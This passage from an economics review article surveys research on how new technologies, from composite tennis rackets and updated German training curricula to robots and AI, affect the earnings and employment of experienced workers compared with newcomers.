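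| Outcome | Innovation by own firm | Innovation by competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's profits | +5.6 percent | −4.1 percent |
| Earnings growth, average worker | +0.8 points | −1.2 points |
| Earnings growth, top 5 percent of earners in the industry | +2.6 points | −4.0 points |
| Probability of involuntary job loss | −0.33 points | +0.81 points |

For each 1 percent change in profits, workers' earnings change by about 0.14 percent when their own firm innovates and by about 0.29 percent when a competitor does. Green and colleagues attribute the difference to growing firms giving part of the gain to new hires, while a shrinking firm's losses fall on its existing workers.

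They also found that a firm's patents raised its profits by 9.3 percent when they differed from its earlier ones, compared with 3.9 percent when they were more incremental, but raised the pay of top earners by slightly less (2.3 points, compared with 2.8). Obsolete skills could produce this pattern, but Green and colleagues attribute it to human capital that is specific to a product. If a rival captures the market for a product, an engineer who knows that product well loses a job that suited her, even if engineers' methods have not changed.

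Competition between firms does not seem to explain the top earners' losses from labor-augmenting technology. The controls in the main paper remove effects that everyone in an industry shares, but they would miss a tendency for the best-paid people in an innovative industry to fare worse than their colleagues. If that tendency explained the losses, labor-saving exposure should also hurt the best-paid the most, because the same industries tend to have high exposure to both kinds of technology. But labor-saving exposure does not follow this pattern. In the August 2022 version, Kogan and colleagues also found that earnings rose after breakthroughs in a worker's industry that had little to do with her own tasks, and that the best-paid workers gained the most.

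## Evidence from single technologies, training courses and AI

The US earnings records show who lost pay after a technology arrived, but not what those people knew. Relative pay therefore serves as a proxy for skill, though it may also include a rent. Other researchers have observed skill more directly by studying a sport with public performance records and a country whose laws specify what each trainee learns.

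### New rackets in professional tennis

Fillmore and Hall (2021), in *Technological Change and Obsolete Skills*, studied men's professional tennis, where players switched from wooden to composite rackets between 1978 and 1984. The new frames, made of carbon fiber and resin, let players put much more topspin on the ball. Topspin makes the ball dip into the court, so they could hit harder without missing. But to take full advantage, they had to change their grip, stance and swing, which older players had spent years perfecting with wooden rackets.

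In Fillmore and Hall's model, a player has some amount of control, x, and of power and spin, y. His quality is

quality = A × x^λ × y^(1−λ),

where A measures how good the racket is overall and λ how much control matters. The composite racket raised A and lowered λ. In an invented example, A rises from 1 to 1.6 and λ falls from 0.7 to 0.4. A veteran with 8 units of control and 2 of power improves from 5.3 to 5.6, while a newcomer with 3 units of each improves from 3.0 to 4.8. The veteran is right to switch, but his lead over the newcomer shrinks from 76 percent to 16 percent. Only the lead matters in tennis, because one player's win is another's loss.

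Fillmore and Hall used match results from 1970 to 2014 to estimate each player's quality in each year. Tall players did slightly worse than short ones before the new rackets and better afterwards, which suggests that the rackets changed which abilities helped players win. The correlation between players' ranks in one year and the next fell sharply during the transition and returned to its trend around 1990. Younger players gained on older ones, who became relatively more likely to quit. The disruption lasted for two to four generations of players.

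These results are hard to explain by lost rents, since bargaining power and seniority don't help a player win matches. But tennis may have become more physical, which would have favored younger players regardless of their training. Fillmore and Hall found no similar drop in the ages of Olympic athletes over the same years, which is evidence against a general trend toward younger athletes but not against a change in the physical demands of tennis. They also found that the average age of American farmers fell temporarily, relative to the general population, after tractors arrived, and that the same happened to architects after drafting software arrived. Both declines are consistent with experienced workers losing their advantage, although the average age of a workforce also depends on how many young people join it.

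### Updated training courses in Germany

German vocational trainees usually split their week between a company and a school for about three years. Under a 1969 law, nearly all of these courses follow a binding national curriculum, so the date a worker started training shows which version of the curriculum she was taught. Salomons, vom Baur and Zierahn-Weilage (2025) used this in *Expertise at Work* to compare workers who trained for the same occupation under old and new curricula.

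New technology was one reason for the updates. In an average year, 3.8 percent of curricula changed, and a one-standard-deviation increase in an occupation's exposure to digital patents raised the probability of a change by 1.24 percentage points. Salomons and her co-authors examined 365 updates. They compared people who started training up to five years before an update with those who started up to five years after it, and used occupations with no update as a control group.

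In their first five years of work, people with the new training earned up to 3.3 percent more per day than those with the old training. The gain reached 5.5 percent when the update was technology-intensive. The gain first appeared in the third group of trainees to follow a new curriculum, perhaps because some firms were slow to teach it. Better recruits don't seem to explain the gain, since the trainees' earlier schooling, age and exam pass rates did not change. The gain is about two thirds smaller among workers at the same employer, so much of the benefit came from getting a job at a better-paying firm.

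As these newcomers arrived, workers aged 55 to 65 in the same occupation had wage losses of up to 9.7 percent. Younger incumbents kept their wages but changed occupation more often. In an earlier study that Salomons and colleagues cite, Janssen and Mohrenweiser (2018) also found that incumbents in a single German occupation fared worse after computer-controlled machine tools entered the curriculum.

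This is the closest match to the account of Kogan and his co-authors, because newcomers with identifiable new skills gain while veterans of the same occupation lose. But the German losses begin at age 55, whereas in the US records, which stop at 55, labor-augmenting technology already reduces earnings at ages 35 to 45. Younger Germans may have had enough working years left to make relearning or changing occupation worthwhile, a choice that the November 2025 model leaves out. Lost rents may also have contributed to the older workers' losses, some of which came from moving to lower-paying firms.

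### Job losers, technology booms and robots

Kogan and colleagues cite three other studies that give less direct evidence linking outdated skills to lower pay. Braxton and Taska (2020) found that people who lose their jobs fare worse if the skills required in their occupation are changing. This may help explain why job loss accounts for so much of the top earners' losses in the US records. Deming and Noray (2020) found that the pay advantage of science and engineering jobs, where skill requirements change often, declines as workers age. Hombert and Matray (2021) found that French workers who began their careers in information technology around the time of the dot-com crash later earned much less than workers in other sectors. Workers who join a new field early may therefore not keep their gains, because their skills can also go out of date.

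Dauth and co-authors (2021) found the opposite pattern in Germany, where robots raised the earnings of incumbent workers and hurt new entrants. Robots mainly save labor, so under both the vintage account and the task-based model, incumbents in the affected jobs should lose. Kogan and colleagues suggest that European labor markets may work differently. For example, a firm that finds it hard to dismiss people may retrain its staff and hire fewer newcomers. But institutions can't be the whole explanation, because Humlum (2019) and Bessen and co-authors (2023) also studied European workers and found losses among production workers, especially older ones.

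### The 2023 forecast for AI

In the late 2023 version of their paper, Kogan and colleagues used their model to forecast how AI would affect incumbents' earnings. They asked GPT-4 whether AI could do each task with little or no human help. They treated AI as a substitute for labor in the tasks it could do this way and as a complement in the rest. They also asked GPT-4 whether these uses of AI were already feasible or soon would be. To set the size of the shock, they assumed that the worst-affected occupation would lose 10 percent of its earnings over five years, before counting any loss of skill. That is about the rate at which order clerks fell behind other clerks after electronic commerce arrived.

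The table shows the forecast for some of the occupation groups, as percentage changes in incumbents' earnings over five years.

| Occupation group | Automation | Higher productivity | Loss of skill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office and administrative | −6.9 | +6.8 | −8.6 | −8.7 |
| Transportation | −5.6 | +5.1 | −6.4 | −6.9 |
| Production | −5.5 | +3.4 | −4.3 | −6.3 |
| Sales | −3.8 | +8.1 | −10.2 | −5.9 |
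| Computer and mathematical | −2.0 | +5.8 | −7.3 | −3.5 |
| Management | −0.7 | +4.7 | −5.8 | −1.9 |
| All occupations | −2.7 | +5.0 | −6.2 | −4.0 |

Without the loss of skill, the average incumbent would gain about 2.2 percent. In every row, the loss of skill is about 1.26 times the gain from higher productivity, because the model multiplies the same exposure by two fixed numbers estimated from earlier technologies. The forecast therefore assumes that with AI tools the average incumbent will lose more from lost skill than she gains from higher productivity. If AI destroyed skill at a little over a third of the assumed rate, the average loss would disappear.

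Kogan and colleagues warned that the skill losses could be much smaller than this, because AI is probably the first vintage of its kind. They also left out the gains that spread through an industry when it becomes more productive, and they were more confident in the ranking of occupations than in the size of the losses. They cited an experiment by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) in support of the skill effect. In that experiment, a generative AI tool raised productivity only among less skilled workers, which would make sense if the skilled workers' knowledge did not carry over to the new way of working.

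### Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

So far, the youngest workers seem to be the ones falling behind. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analyzed payroll records from ADP, a US payroll company. Their sample covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at a fixed group of firms, through June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a large language model could do or help with, then divided them into five equal groups.

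Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. This gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Firms have mainly hired fewer young people and have not dismissed more of them, and base pay has changed little.

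Brynjolfsson and his co-authors suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, which people learn from courses and textbooks, more easily than tacit knowledge, which comes with practice. They found that employment fell among young workers in occupations that rely on codified knowledge and grew faster among experienced workers in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge. In their explanation, AI makes experience more valuable, whereas Kogan and colleagues expect labor-augmenting technology to make part of it obsolete.

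The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, partly because the payroll study counts jobs, whereas the vintage account mainly concerns earnings. In the US records, an occupation can add jobs while its incumbents' earnings fall, so stable employment among experienced workers doesn't show that they have kept their earnings. The finding on base pay makes a large loss less likely. But base pay excludes bonuses and equity, as Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) note in a summary of their results, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. Bonuses and equity can make up much of the income of the best-paid, who have the most to lose in Kogan and colleagues' account.

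The young workers in the payroll study also differ from the entrants in the earnings records, who had all found work in a new industry and stayed. That group excludes people whom no firm hired, so entrants' pay could rise while fewer people get in. A 23-year-old may have outdated skills if her course taught her to do by hand what AI now does. If young people can have outdated skills, age is a poor guide to who will lose out, and the theory's prediction is less definite.

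The declines are concentrated in occupations where AI mostly does the task, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who classified occupations using records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Employment is flat or rising in occupations where AI mostly helps a person do the task, especially for experienced workers. The vintage account also predicts that labor-saving technology reduces employment and labor-augmenting technology raises it. However, it implies that labor-saving technology hurts workers of all ages, and here only the young have fallen behind. The German robots are a closer parallel, since newcomers bore the losses in both cases.

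Timing may explain some of the difference. The payroll data cover less than four years since ChatGPT's release, and an employer can stop hiring juniors long before it reorganizes the work of its senior staff. Experienced workers' earnings could still fall. So far, however, the payroll results count against the simple prediction that newcomers will gain from AI while veterans lose.

It is also uncertain how much of the gap AI has caused. Brookings, a US research institute, reviewed the evidence and found it inconclusive, and called claims of harm to particular groups premature. Its review covers the 2025 version of the payroll study as well as research with different findings. Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025) found in a national survey that unemployment rose less among workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. Iscenko and Millet (2026) found that job postings in exposed occupations began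 to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and attributed this to rising interest rates. Firms had also hired too many people during the pandemic. Measures of exposure also differ. Several clerical occupations rank high on what AI could do but low on how much people use it. This matters for the 2023 forecast, whose largest predicted losses are in office work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer some of these objections in the 2026 revision of their payroll study. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations or control for remote work. But it shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. They present their results as descriptive facts and do not claim to have measured the effect of AI.

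### Shifting tasks and retraining

Papanikolaou's later work with other economists suggests two ways incumbents can limit their losses. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) used résumés and job postings to identify which tasks firms applied AI to between 2010 and 2023. When AI takes over one task, a worker can spend more time on the others. An accountant can do other work if software files expense reports, but a customer service agent has little else to do if a chatbot handles most of her tasks.

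In Papanikolaou and co-authors' model, demand for an occupation depends on its tasks' average exposure to AI and on how concentrated that exposure is in a few tasks. A one-standard-deviation increase in average exposure reduced an occupation's share of its firm's employment by about 14.5 percent over five years. A one-standard-deviation increase in concentration raised it by about 7.5 percent. These estimates use an instrument based on which universities a firm usually hires from, since some universities produced many more AI graduates than others. Firms that adopted AI also grew faster, which offset much of the remaining loss.

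In the November 2025 model of Kogan and colleagues, workers cannot redirect their effort in this way. If an incumbent can spend more time on tasks where her old skills still count, she should lose less than that model predicts, at least when AI affects only a few of her tasks. But Hampole and colleagues measured employment, not the pay of newcomers relative to veterans, and their data mostly predate generative AI.

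*Labor, Despite AI*, a set of slides from July 2026 by Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues, including Papanikolaou, Schmidt and Seegmiller, examines pay at firms that adopted AI in 2021 or 2022. It links a Census survey of firms to workers' tax records. After adoption, the wages of workers in the tenth of occupations most exposed to AI grew 2 to 3 percent more than those of other workers at the same firm. At firms that reduced their workforce, however, the exposed workers' wages fell behind by 5.7 to 7.3 log points (about 6 to 7 percent).

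The average gain conflicts with the 2023 forecast, in which incumbents in every occupation group lose. The most skilled people within an occupation may still have lost, because the comparison is between more and less exposed occupations. Chequer and colleagues also warn that a 2023 survey may not capture the effects of modern generative AI. Many of the heaviest users of AI in the survey were developing it themselves, unlike an office whose staff start using a chatbot.

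In the model that accompanies these results, workers have some skills that AI can take over and others that it can't, and unemployed people can retrain to build up the second kind. Chequer and colleagues simulated 20 years of rapid change, including a 90 percent fall in the cost of adopting AI and a ninefold increase in exposure. Long-run unemployment stayed below 6.5 percent, partly because workers retrained and partly because firms in the model still need workers to generate the data that AI learns from. If AI can improve without that data, workers are worth less to firms, and the simulation is too optimistic.

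### When AI makes a task easier

AI could also erode skilled workers' advantage by letting less skilled people do the same work. Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, added this possibility, which they called simplification, to a task-based model. In the model, a worker's output in a task depends on how well her skills match what the task requires. AI can take over the task, make everyone faster at it, or simplify it by reducing the skill it requires. Simplification helps the least skilled workers most.

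Althoff and Reichardt estimated the model from the careers of Americans whom a national survey has followed since 1979, and used language models to judge how AI could change each task. In their middle scenario, average wages rise by 28 percent, and the ratio of wages at the 90th percentile to those at the 10th falls by 24 percent. Simplification causes most of the fall in inequality. If less skilled workers find AI harder to adopt, as current usage suggests, the wage ratio falls by 15 percent and average wages rise by only 0.3 percent.

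The occupations that gain the most jobs in this model are often those whose relative wages fall the most, because making work easier lets more people do it. Simplification can therefore raise employment and lower pay together, as skill displacement does in Kogan and colleagues' model, but it can do so even when no one's knowledge is specific to an old technology. Experiments in which AI helps less skilled workers the most fit both explanations, because skilled workers' knowledge may not carry over to the new tool, or the task may now require less skill.

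The two explanations differ on whether training in the new technology should raise pay. If tasks have only become simpler, newcomers should earn little extra for being well trained, but if new skills have replaced old ones, up-to-date training should raise pay, as it did in Germany after the curriculum updates. There is no comparable study for AI yet. Althoff and Reichardt predict that the returns to skill will fall and that lower-skilled workers will be able to compete for jobs that were previously out of reach. That should make it easier for inexperienced people to enter exposed occupations, but the payroll data show that employers have been hiring fewer inexperienced workers in those occupations.
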